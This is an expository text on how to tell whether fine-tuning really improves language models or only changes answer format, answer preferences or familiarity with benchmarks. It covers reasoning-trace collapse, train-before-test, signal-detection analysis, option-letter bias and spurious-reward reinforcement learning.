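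The paper's comparison with T0, an earlier instruction-tuned model, shows how much constrained decoding can raise a score. T0 scored 34.0% on the classification tasks, below random guessing, but only 64.6% of its answers were permitted labels. When Kung and Peng forced it to choose a permitted label every time, it scored 51.3% and overtook their own tuned model, which rose only from 44.3% to 47.1% under the same constraint.

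T0's figures also give a rough measure of how misleading it can be to judge a model only by its valid answers. T0 was right on 52.7% of its valid answers. If constrained decoding left those answers unchanged, it was right on about 48.8% of the remaining questions, so those questions were only slightly harder for it. Dividing the unconstrained score by the share of valid answers would have predicted the constrained score to within 1.4 points. This is one model on one set of tasks, and easy classification questions may show the effect less than hard mathematics would.

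### Missing reasoning in current models

Many current models write a reasoning trace between special markers before their final answer. Fine-tuning on questions and answers without such traces can disrupt this behavior. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four open reasoning models on 2,674 chemistry questions and tested them on chemistry, GSM8K and coding. They counted a trace as valid if it was complete, not empty and clearly separate from the final answer. Each test used 256 questions, and the results after fine-tuning are averages over two training seeds.

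Three of their results show what the identity can and cannot explain:

| Model and benchmark | Share with valid traces | Accuracy with a valid trace | Product of the two | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, GSM8K | 99.6% → 44.9% | 96.9% → 92.2% | 96.5% → 41.4% | 96.5% → 41.4% |
| Nemotron-7B, chemistry | 73.0% → 97.9% | 46.5% → 45.7% | 33.9% → 44.7% | 34.0% → 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 98.4% → 60.2% | 96.8% → 98.4% | 95.3% → 59.2% | 95.3% → 79.5% |

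Olmo lost 55 points on a benchmark that the fine-tuning did not target, and about 53 of them come from missing traces. In the run that the researchers examined, 55.1% of the GSM8K answers broke off inside the trace, but only 0.4% reached the token limit. The model had stopped early, so a higher limit would not have helped. A change in which questions it finished can't account for much of the loss either. Before fine-tuning, it solved 96.5% of all the questions, so its earlier accuracy was at least 92% on any subset covering 44.9% of them.

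Nemotron shows the same kind of gain after training on data that included reasoning traces from a stronger model, GPT-5-mini. Its chemistry score rose by almost 11 points while accuracy among answers with valid traces stayed level, which could mean that the model only learned to finish its answers. It may also have improved at chemistry, which was the trained subject. The base model had failed to complete 27% of its traces, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer answers are more often wrong even when they are complete, which suggests that unfinished answers tend to come from harder questions. If so, keeping accuracy level while also answering those questions would be a real improvement. The identity can place the base model's corrected score only between 34% and 61%, and the fine-tuned score is itself uncertain by about 7 points.

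For Qwen the product is 20 points below the actual score. The grader accepted correct answers whether or not a trace came first, and 21.7% of Qwen's answers had an empty trace. If the unfinished answers all scored zero, Qwen got about 93% of these empty-trace answers right. In chemistry its valid traces disappeared completely while its score rose from 28.9% to 54.1%. "Valid" therefore has to mean that the grader can use the answer. If some other outputs can also score, the identity needs a second term:

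score = *v* × *a* + (1 − *v*) × *b*

where *v* is the valid share, *a* is the accuracy among valid outputs and *b* is the accuracy among the rest.

### Giving every model the same practice

A model can write perfectly readable answers and still lose marks because it has had little practice with the kind of task. No parser can correct for that. In the train-before-test method, the researcher collects practice data that resembles the test but contains none of its questions, fine-tunes both the base model and the fine-tuned model on all of it, and only then tests them. The quantity of interest becomes

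gain after practice = *S*(fine-tuned + practice) − *S*(base + practice)

Suppose a base model scores 40% and its fine-tuned version scores 60%, and practice raises them to 62% and 65%. The fine-tuned model's lead shrinks from 20 points to 3, so practice can produce most of the gain that the original fine-tuning produced.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues developed the method for their comparison of older and newer models. In the 2025 version, which covers 56 models, they estimated the newer models' lead with a regression:

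*A* = α · max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + θ*N* + *r* + ε

*A* is accuracy, *C* is the computation used for pretraining, *c*ₑ is the point where scores begin to rise above the chance level *r*, and ε is noise. *N* is 1 for models from after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. With the larger set of models, θ was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, and practice again removed nearly all of that lead. The practice consisted of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, each repeated three times.

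The researchers then checked the method on a gap with a known cause. They fine-tuned one copy of each of the older models on the practice data and left the other unchanged. The fine-tuned copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than those of the newer models. After both copies went through the full practice, the leads fell to 0.6 points. The experiment resembles comparing a single fine-tuned model with its base, and it shows that the method can remove a gain that came from task practice.

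Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model on up to 50,000 training examples for each benchmark, tried three learning rates, and kept the checkpoint that scored best on separate validation questions. That left 1,464 fine-tuned models. They then checked whether the benchmarks ranked the models in the same order.

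The study measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 without practice to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on average on about 76% of model pairs before practice and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

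Some of the largest changes in rank were among instruction-tuned models. In the paper's example ranking for question answering, the base version of Gemma-2-9B ranked first and the instruction-tuned version ranked 17th. After practice, they ranked first and second. Instruction tuning had made the model look worse at a task it could still do, so unequal practice can make a model look less capable than it is, as well as more capable.

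Heavy practice might impose its own ranking on the models, so better agreement alone does not prove that the method isolates ability. However, in the paper's results for base models, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) before any practice already predicted the scores after it. The practice therefore seems to reveal a difference that pretraining had made.

### Practising on the test questions

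Train-before-test needs a suitable practice set, and many reasoning benchmarks have none. AIME has no official training questions, and the practice set for MMLU consists largely of reading comprehension, although MMLU tests general knowledge. The choice of practice data can also decide the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset, more than the gains Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for the three trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model.

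Wang and Heckel replace the practice set with two stages of reinforcement learning on the benchmark itself. The model first trains on one question with a known answer. For MATH-500 they chose a question from the easiest level, which could teach the model little mathematics but did show it what a rewarded answer looks like. The model then trains on the test questions without the answer key. It writes 32 answers to each question, and GRPO rewards those that match the most common final answer. This stage runs for 300 steps of four questions each, so the model sees each of the 500 MATH-500 questions two or three times.

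They put Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its fine-tuned versions through both stages. In the original papers' scores, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by 27.07 points on average. After alignment, the gap nearly vanished, and the base model beat several versions that had previously outscored it. The pattern was similar for the 1.5-billion-parameter models and across MATH-500, AIME and OlympiadBench.

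DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's reasoning, was the exception and kept its lead after alignment, so the alignment does not simply push every model to the same score. The test may understate that lead because Wang and Heckel limited answers to 3,072 tokens, while Hochlehnert and colleagues gave the same family of models 32,768.

The 27-point starting gap is less certain than the gap after alignment. Wang and Heckel measured the aligned scores themselves but took the direct scores from the original papers, whose prompts and settings differed. Part of the 27 points may therefore be the baseline error that Chandak and colleagues describe, which a better prompt could have removed without any training. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' single set-up, SimpleRL-Zoo, LIMR and Oat-Zero led the base model by 12 to 15 points on MATH-500. A cleaner experiment would measure every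 model in one set-up before and after alignment.

The same caution applies to Wang and Heckel's results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Benchmark | Base model | Oat-Zero version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.6% → 40.5% | 50.0% → 46.3% | 49.4 → 5.8 points |
| OlympiadBench | 0.1% → 9.6% | 14.7% → 12.5% | 14.6 → 2.9 points |

The gap narrowed mostly because the base model's scores rose, but the trained version's scores also fell, by 3.7 and 2.2 points. Either the alignment harmed it slightly or the original paper's settings suited it better. The base model went from 0.6% to 40.5% with the help of one known answer, so it could almost certainly do much of this mathematics beforehand.

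The method also worked outside mathematics. On a benchmark of clinical diagnosis, alignment raised the score of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model from 21.9% to 42.3%, and that of a medical version of Gemma from 69.4% to 86%. Alignment also takes less time than fine-tuning on a practice set. On GSM8K with a small Qwen model, alignment and testing took 6.6 times as long as testing alone, compared with 32 times for SFT. The method does not suit code generation, because two correct programs rarely look alike and the most common output is little help in identifying one that works.

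### Does the practice itself teach?

If practice teaches the skill itself, the base model can catch up with the fine-tuned model even when the original fine-tuning taught the skill too. A researcher would then wrongly attribute the fine-tuned model's gain to familiarity with the test.

This is a serious problem for practice with labelled data. A model that works through 600,000 mathematics problems three times probably learns some mathematics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues created a gap and then removed it, which shows that practice can cancel the effect of earlier practice, but not that the effect was only familiarity. The safest interpretation of their result is that the practice data could give the older models whatever the newer ones had gained.

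Wang and Heckel's method gives the model far less to learn from, but it trains on the test questions, so models might merely be fitting those particular questions. To check this, the researchers split MATH-500 at random into two halves of 250 questions, aligned each model on one half, and tested it on both. Scores were only slightly lower on the unseen half, so memorised questions can't explain the base model's rise.

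The split cannot show whether the practice taught a skill, because a skill and familiarity would both carry over to the other half. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training questions gives nearly the same score as reinforcement learning on its test questions. Close agreement between the halves is therefore normal for questions from one source, whatever the model has learned.

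Other researchers also treat both stages of the alignment as ways to improve reasoning. In *Spurious Rewards*, training on one example raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 24.4 points, majority voting raised it by 26.5, and correct answers raised it by 28.8. All three gains are measured from the same low baseline of 49.4%, but the methods can still be compared with one another because the set-up was the same. Wang and Heckel's alignment therefore gives the base model a brief version of much the same training that the models it is compared with had already received, so it is not surprising that the base model catches up.

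However, the course is limited in what it can teach, because its only outside information about which answers are right is one known answer. Every other reward comes from the model's own votes. These rewards can make the model more consistent. Suppose the model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of two wrong answers 30% of the time. The right answer will usually win the vote, and training then moves the model from 40% towards 100%. If a wrong answer wins, training moves the model towards 0%. The average score therefore moves towards the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct.

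This goes beyond practice with a format, since the model's answers in the example were readable all along, but it falls short of learning new mathematics. Wang and Heckel's term for what the alignment removes, "task familiarity", is therefore too narrow. Their results fit equally well with the view that the original reinforcement learning mostly made the models more consistent, and that the alignment did the same for the base model. The distilled model's lead fits this view too, because SFT on a stronger model's reasoning adds information that the base model's own votes do not contain.

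Wang and Heckel tested each stage alone, and their results give some support to this reading. On MATH-500 with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, voting alone helped more than the single example alone, and the two together helped most. If the model had lacked only the format, the single example should have been nearly enough. But the comparison is not decisive, because voting can also teach the format, since answers that the parser cannot read are never rewarded.

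On the clinical benchmark, voting without the single example failed. A general-purpose Qwen model ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses and scored 25.0%. Its early votes were too inaccurate to serve as an answer key, and unanimous agreement on one diagnosis earned the full reward. A researcher who uses this kind of practice therefore has to read the answers as well as the scores, because a failed alignment can make a base model seem to lack an ability it has.

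A vote among the base model's answers would separate consistency from new ability more directly. The researcher keeps the prompt and parser constant, samples 32 answers to each question, and scores only the most common one. If this score matches the fine-tuned model's single-answer accuracy, greater consistency could account for the whole gain. If the fine-tuned model's most common answers are right much more often than the base model's, consistency alone can't explain the gain, and fine-tuning has changed which answer the model tends to reach.

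## Did the model only change which answers it prefers?

Many benchmarks offer a short, fixed list of answers, such as "yes" and "no" or the letters A to D. Fine-tuning often changes which answer a model defaults to when it can't work out the right one, and the score rises if the new default is more common in the answer key than the old one. Regrading the stored answers more leniently won't reveal this change, because the original grader could already parse them.

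### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates the ability to tell two cases apart from the preference for one answer. On a yes/no test, the hit rate *H* is the share of questions with the correct answer "yes" to which the model answers "yes". The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of questions with the correct answer "no" to which it also answers "yes". The theory supposes that each question gives the model some amount of evidence for "yes", and that the model answers "yes" when the evidence passes a threshold. If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for each correct answer, then

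d' = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −(z(*H*) + z(*F*))/2

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and a negative value means a preference for "yes".

Suppose that 70% of the correct answers on a test are "yes", and that fine-tuning makes a model readier to answer "yes" without making it more sensitive:

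| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate *H* | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| False-alarm rate *F* | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Sensitivity d' | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Criterion c | 0.14 | −0.39 |
| Accuracy with 70% "yes" in the key | 63.0% | 69.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 65.0% | 64.1% |
| Accuracy with 30% "yes" in the key | 67.0% | 58.4% |

Accuracy on this test is 0.7 × *H* + 0.3 × (1 − *F*), so extra hits count for more than extra false alarms. Balanced accuracy, the average of *H* and 1 − *F*, falls slightly. It is the score the model would get if the answer key were evenly split. On a key with 30% "yes", the same change in the model would lower accuracy by 8.6 points. The improved score of 69.7% is still just below the 70% that the model would get by answering "yes" to everything.

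The formulas also limit how much a change of preference can explain. With d' at 0.78, the best threshold for this key gives an accuracy of about 72.4%. If the fine-tuned model had scored 80%, it would have had to become more sensitive, provided the bell-curve assumption holds.

A model that never gives a false alarm has *F* = 0, and z(0) is infinite. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) uses the standard remedy, which replaces a rate of *x* answers out of *n* with (*x* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1). It also converts sensitivity, d', to balanced accuracy. For a model with no preference for either answer, a d' of 1 corresponds to 69% and a d' of 2 to 84%.

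### Gains from more "yes" answers on POPE

POPE is a benchmark for hallucination in models that read images. Each question is whether a given object is in a picture, and half of the correct answers are "yes". Several contrastive decoding methods had raised scores on it. They run the model a second time on a distorted input and subtract the second run's answer scores from the first run's, which should cancel answers the model favors regardless of the picture. These methods don't change the model's weights, so they are not fine-tuning, but a fine-tuned model could gain on POPE in the same way.

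Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that the methods mostly turned "no" answers into "yes" answers. This helped on sets of questions where the model had been answering "yes" too seldom and hurt where it had been answering "yes" too often. They also tried a rule that changed the answer to "yes" whenever the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" were close. The rule adds no information about the picture. Because the key is evenly split, the accuracy and the share of "yes" answers are enough to calculate *H* and *F*, and from them d' and c:

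| Questions and method (LLaVA-v1.5-7B) | "Yes" answers | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO random, ordinary decoding | 39.2% | 87.1% | 2.75 | 0.66 |
| COCO random, visual contrastive decoding | 46.4% | 88.6% | 2.46 | 0.19 |
| COCO random, "yes" when close | 44.2% | 89.6% | 2.67 | 0.35 |
| GQA adversarial, ordinary decoding | 54.0% | 80.9% | 1.77 | −0.15 |
| GQA adversarial, visual contrastive decoding | 63.3% | 78.0% | 1.74 | −0.49 |

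Contrastive decoding did not raise sensitivity on either set. The criterion moved towards "yes" on both, and accuracy rose on one and fell on the other.

In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with an even simpler control, shifting the balance between "yes" and "no" by the same constant on all 9,000 questions. The best constant gave 86.86% accuracy, compared with 85.49% for ordinary decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods they tested. They chose the constant on the test questions, but fitting a single number to 9,000 questions can't inflate a score by much. The same control would work for fine-tuning. A researcher can choose the constant for the base model on separate questions, then check how much of the fine-tuned model's lead remains.

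In *Beyond Seeing* (2026), after the model was fine-tuned on pairs of better and worse answers, the share of its "yes" answers on POPE that were right rose from 89.9% to between 90.3% and 90.7%, but its hit rate fell from 79.1% to about 78%. A slightly more cautious threshold for answering "yes" would have both effects. The differences are about a point and have no error estimates, so they may be noise, but reporting only the first figure would have shown an improvement.

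### Preferences for option letters

Models also prefer some letters in multiple-choice tests. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied 20 models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. On 1,000 MMLU questions with correct answers spread evenly across the letters, Llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Llama-30B scored 53.1% with the options in their original order, 68.2% when every correct answer was moved to A, and 41.2% when every correct answer was moved to D. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 14 points higher than Llama-30B in the original order, but 3 points lower when every correct answer was at A.

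The preference could be for the letter A or for whichever option comes first. To find out which, Zheng and colleagues removed the letters and had the models choose the text of an option. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four answer positions fell from 5.5 points to 1.0. Shuffling the letters instead of removing them barely changed the standard deviation. The letters were therefore the main cause of this model's preference, although some other models still clearly preferred certain positions without the letters.

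Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction, called PriDe. It assumes that the probability a model gives to a letter is proportional to its general preference for that letter (the prior) multiplied by its belief in the option printed there. For questions with four options, it works as follows:

1. Take a small sample of the test questions, for example 5%, and ask each one four times, rotating the options so that every option appears once at every letter.
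2. For each letter, average the logarithm of its probability over the four rotations. Every option has contributed once to every letter's average, so the options' effects are equal and any remaining difference comes from the letters. Convert the averages back into probabilities that add up to 1.
3. Average the results over the sampled questions to get one prior for the model.
4. On every other question, divide each letter's probability by its prior and choose the letter with the largest result.

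Suppose the model's prior is 0.40 for A, 0.30 for B, 0.20 for C and 0.10 for D, and on one question it gives the letters probabilities of 0.38, 0.34, 0.18 and 0.10. Without correction, it chooses A. Dividing by the prior gives 0.95, 1.13, 0.90 and 1.00, so the corrected answer is B. The method never uses the answer key. To test a gain, a researcher has to estimate separate priors for the base model and the fine-tuned model, because training may have changed the model's preference for certain letters.

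### What fine-tuning does to these preferences

Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, trained Llama 2 models to answer multiple-choice questions with only a letter. After training on MMLU questions, the 13-billion-parameter model favoured B. It scored 59.2% on the original test, 64.6% when every correct answer was B and 54.8% when every correct answer was A. The same base model, trained separately on a commonsense benchmark, chose B much less often than the other letters. The preferences were weaker after commonsense training, where the correct letters were about equally common, than after MMLU training, where they were not. This suggests that models pick up preferences from how often each letter is correct in the training data. But the researchers measured the preferences only after training and gave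 each model a different test, so the base model or the test questions may explain part of the difference.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's preference for certain answer letters. In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) trained two small Llama models on past questions from the American bar exam. Llama 2 had favoured C and Llama 3 had favoured D. With more training examples, both preferences shrank and accuracy rose, which the researchers took as a sign that the models were learning the task. They also warned that a model can match the letter frequencies of the answer key without getting any question right.

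Most of the gain in that study probably came from better answer formatting. With ten training examples per area of law, Llama 3's average score rose from 35.8% to 51.6%, while the share of malformed answers fell from 30.5% to 1.6%. If malformed answers scored zero, accuracy among the readable ones rose only from 51.5% to 52.4%. By the same calculation, Llama 2's accuracy rose from 32.3% to 33.5%. Neither a weaker letter preference nor better legal reasoning can have contributed much at that stage. Llama 2 later reached 36.8% with few malformed answers left to fix, so that part of its gain needs another explanation.

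Correcting both models in a comparison gives clearer evidence. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, calculated each answer's average log-probability over 100 questions with an even key, then subtracted it from that answer's log-probability on the remaining questions. They applied this to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and to its instruction-tuned version, on tests with even keys. Averaging their results by type of test gives the instruction-tuned model's lead in points:

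| Tests | Lead before correction | Lead after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Four yes/no sets | 12.2 | 0.3 |
| Two sets on whether one sentence follows from another | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Four groups of MMLU subjects | 3.9 | 4.1 |

Almost all of the gain from instruction tuning on the yes/no tests came from a change in answer preference, but none of the gain on MMLU did. The largest effect was on bAbI, a set of simple reading questions, where the base model gave the same answer 91% of the time. Correcting for this preference raised its score from 59.0% to 87.9%, almost level with the tuned model's corrected 88.7%. Answer bias can therefore distort a comparison even when the answer key is balanced. Balancing the key prevents a model from gaining points by favouring the more common answer, but a model with a strong preference still loses points, and fine-tuning can recover them.

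### Two behaviours behind one bias score

Researchers often measure option bias by how unevenly a model's answers fall across the letters. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show that this single number combines two behaviours. They ask each question once for every rotation of its options. If the model sticks to the same option throughout, its answers land once on each letter and add no unevenness. Only questions on which it changes its mind can make the totals uneven, so

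standard deviation of the letters' shares = flip rate × positional skew

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's chosen option changes when the options are reordered. The positional skew is the standard deviation of the shares of those questions' answers that go to each letter. If one model flips on 40% of questions and spreads those answers 35%, 35%, 15% and 15% over A to D, its score, the product of the two measures, is 0.04. A model that flips on 20% and spreads them 45%, 45%, 5% and 5% also scores 0.04, although it is half as likely to change its answer.

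Ok and colleagues tested 41 checkpoints from seven model families on 12 benchmarks. More accurate models flipped less (rank correlation −0.95), and models tended to flip on questions where their two leading options were close in probability. The skew followed the letter preference that PriDe estimates. A drop in the overall bias score after fine-tuning could therefore mean that the model has become more confident in its answers or has lost a preference for certain letters.

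The two behaviours also respond to different corrections. PriDe reduced the skew but barely changed the flip rate. Asking each question with its options in the original and reversed order, then multiplying each option's two probabilities, mainly reduced the flip rate. On tests with at least three options, moving all the correct answers from a model's worst letter to its best changed accuracy by 16.7 points on average. PriDe cut this difference to 9.6 points and the reversal method cut it to 8.2.

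PriDe raised average accuracy by only 0.5 points, however. That average covers every rotation, so a model could not raise it by favouring a letter that happens to match the key. If a fine-tuned model leads by several points on the same average, a changed letter preference is unlikely to explain the lead unless the base model's preference was unusually strong. The reversal method raised accuracy by 2.8 points. It also raised the share of questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in every order by 6.2 points, so more stable answers are not necessarily better.

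### Transfer between unrelated tasks

Changes in answer preference can look like transfer between unrelated subjects. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model separately on datasets for mathematics, code, sentiment, toxicity and sentence comparison, and tested each version on the other datasets. They concluded that the balance of answers and the length of outputs in the training data mattered more for transfer than the similarity between datasets.

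Their scores on Flipkart, a set of shop reviews, fit the first part of that conclusion. About 81% of the reviews are positive, 14% negative and 5% neutral. Training on toxicity detection raised the base model's score from 63.6% to 83.9%, only a little more than a model would get by calling every review positive. Training on two sentence-comparison datasets instead lowered it to 12.1% and 5.9%, close to the shares of negative and neutral reviews.

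The scores on PAWS, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences are paraphrases, are even more suspicious. Two models trained on different mathematics datasets both scored exactly 44.55%, and one trained on Amazon reviews scored exactly 55.45%. The two scores add up to 100%, as they would if the mathematics models always gave one answer and the Amazon model always gave the other. If so, the Amazon model gained 9 points over the base model only by switching from mixed answers to always giving the one that was more often correct. The paper does not report individual answers, which would show whether this happened. It also describes PAWS as evenly split, so this explanation requires the test sample to have been uneven.

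Krishna and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison, in which they raised the share of negative reviews in the Flipkart training data to half and trained again. On IMDB film reviews, which are evenly split, the base model scored 51.5%, the model trained on the original data scored 77.2%, and the model trained on the rebalanced data scored 57.8%. Both trained models labelled too many reviews negative, especially the one trained on rebalanced data. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to treat long reviews as negative, since negative reviews on Flipkart tend to be longer. Both runs used training data on the same subject, so the answer balance, or something that changed with it, accounted for most of the gain. A similar comparison on toxicity is harder to interpret because the paper gives the original model's score as 49.1% in one table and 39.1% in another.

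The evidence about length comes mainly from GSM8K. Training on code raised the base model's score from 9.8% to 19.2%, while training on arithmetic problems with very short answers raised it only to 13.4%. The code answers were closer in length to GSM8K solutions. Similarity between datasets predicted gains poorly. One sentence-comparison dataset closely resembled the mathematics training data but brought no gain on GSM8K, whereas the dissimilar Flipkart reviews brought a gain of 4.8 points. These are selected pairs from what appears to be one training run per dataset, and the paper does not test whether length or answer balance predicts gains across all pairs. Code may also have taught the model to work in steps, which would make its answers both longer and better.

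### When removing a bias is a real improvement

A change in preference can be useful even when sensitivity stays the same. If "yes" is the right answer to 70% of users' questions, the model in the worked example answers more of them correctly after training. The benefit lasts only while "yes" is right that often, and it disappears where a false alarm does much more harm than a miss.

A preference for the letter C, on the other hand, is useless. Removing it helps wherever the model had some idea of the right answer, as on the reading questions in Bhatt and Ivanova's study. Users get a better model, but it would be wrong to claim that instruction tuning had improved its reading comprehension. The benefit may also not carry over to other datasets, models or prompts. When Bhatt and Ivanova reused corrections from one setting in another, the corrections kept at least 80% of their effect on both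 bias and accuracy in 22% of cases across datasets and 10% across models or prompts. A preference that fine-tuning removes under one prompt may therefore still appear under another.

Testing a model on meaningless questions is an easy way to check whether its gain could come from using patterns in the test. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) used 1,000 four-option questions made of random words, with "correct" answers picked at random, so an unbiased model should score 25%. When the prompt included five examples with the correct answer at the same letter as in the test, some models scored above 95%. When the researchers replaced the letters with dashes and asked for the full text of the answer, several models fell close to 25%, though others stayed near 50%. If a fine-tuned model beats its base on such questions, it has become better at using patterns in the test, and some of its gain on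 real questions may come from this too.

### Limits of the separation

Changing the prompt to favour one answer should shift the criterion without changing sensitivity (d'). *Represented but misread* (2026) found this approximately true, since the criterion moved in all 14 usable comparisons and d' moved in three. The criterion depends on the prompt as well as the model, and post-training (the fine-tuning that follows pretraining) made most of the models respond more strongly to a stated base rate. According to *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), the criterion also reflects any bias toward a particular word, such as "no", and a model's criterion on one benchmark often fails to predict its criterion on another. The same analysis applies to a model that refuses more requests after safety training.

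The assumption of bell curves of equal width is more doubtful. If it holds, plotting z(*H*) against z(*F*) at several thresholds should give a line with a slope of 1. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, used three models' log-probabilities for their own answers as the evidence and measured how well these separated right answers from wrong ones. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, from about 0.5 to 0.9, and it was lower in the two instruction-tuned models than in the base model. With a slope below 1, a shift towards "yes" lowers d' and a shift towards "no" raises it, even if the model separates the two cases as well as before.

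This could change how we interpret results on POPE. *CAST* (2026) steers a model's attention within the image, and it cut false alarms from 274 to 120 out of 1,500 while hits fell from 1,360 to 1,277. Accuracy rose from 86.2% to 88.6% and d' from 2.23 to 2.45. A line through the two points has a slope of 0.56, so a shift towards "no" could explain the whole change, without better sensitivity, if this model's curves are as unequal as some of those Cacioli measured. Similarly, the drop in d' under contrastive decoding on the COCO questions fits a shift towards "yes" along a line with a slope of 0.52. But two points can't establish the shape of the curves, and Cacioli studied a different task, so it remains unclear whether sensitivity changed in either case.

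Researchers who have the model's probabilities can avoid the assumption by calculating the area under the curve (AUC). On a yes/no test, this is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question gets a higher score for "yes" than a randomly chosen "no" question. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the AUC. But a higher AUC does not always mean a more capable model. When Cacioli raised the sampling temperature, the AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones rose and the criterion moved. Accuracy fell, in one case from 59.2% to 33.6%, because the temperature had also changed the models' answers. Fine-tuning changes the answers too, so it can move sensitivity, criterion and accuracy together.

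## Why do some models improve when the training rewards are random?

Rewards set by coin flip contain no information about which answers are right. Yet Shao, Li and colleagues found, in *Spurious Rewards* (2025, revised 2026), that random rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B most of the gain on MATH-500 that correct rewards did. Much of that gain may come from the disputed 49% baseline, but about 6 points would remain after correcting it. Researchers have attributed the gain to the training algorithm, memorised test questions, the model's strength and its fit with the task.

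### Five rules for giving rewards

Shao and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on the same collection of mathematics questions and changed only the rule for giving rewards.

| Reward | Which answers earned it | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that matched the answer key | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | Those that matched the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that matched a most common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
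| Random | Half of all answers, by coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Those with something in the final-answer box | 13.8 |

Other accounts of the project give different figures. A co-author's early post, Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, reported gains of 15.8 points for random rewards, 19.8 for format rewards and 24.6 for correct ones. Random rewards have since moved ahead of format rewards, so the order of the lower rows is uncertain.

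Most other models needed informative rewards to improve. Shao and colleagues found that OLMo2-7B improved clearly only with correct rewards, and that random rewards did not improve the Llama models and sometimes made them worse. Random rewards also helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B less on the newest benchmark. On AIME 2024, they added 10.2 points to its score, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, correct rewards had a clear lead, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, which is equivalent to fewer than two questions.

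### A habit that training can amplify

Shao and colleagues' explanation starts with Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code to solve math problems. Before any reinforcement learning, the model did this in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. The answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers in plain language. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose as high as 95.6%.

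More frequent code can explain only part of the gain. If the model had used code 95.6% of the time and kept its old accuracy in each style, its score would have risen from 49.4% to about 59.5%. That is 10 of the 21 points. The paper's results after 150 steps of random rewards, when the score had reached 65.0%, show where the rest might come from:

| Style before → after | Questions | Right before | Right after |
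|---|---|---|---|
| Code → code | 268 | 164 | 155 |
| Code → plain language | 57 | 34 | 41 |
| Plain language → code | 142 | 34 | 98 |
| Plain language → plain language | 33 | 15 | 31 |

Of the 78 extra correct answers, 64 came from questions where the model switched to code. But the model also doubled its correct answers on the 33 questions where it used plain language before and after training, so something besides code must have changed. Shao and colleagues mention that training may also have strengthened the model's tendency to avoid repetition.

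The researchers then tested whether code caused the improvement. When they made the untrained model begin every answer by saying it would use Python, its score rose to 64.4%, almost exactly what Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for the same model with better evaluation settings. Rewarding any answer that contained the word "python" worked at least as well as the prompt. When the researchers instead withheld rewards from answers with Python, format rewards stopped helping. Rewards for incorrect answers still helped as much as before on MATH-500, though less on harder benchmarks. Code therefore looks like the main cause of the gain from format rewards, but not of every gain from an uninformative reward.

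The habit of writing code also helps explain why models differ. An instruction-tuned OLMo model wrote code in 98% of its answers and got only 21% of those right, compared with 40% of its plain-language answers, so strengthening the habit would lower its score. Format rewards alone did lower this model's score, but combining them with a penalty for Python raised it by 8.9 points.

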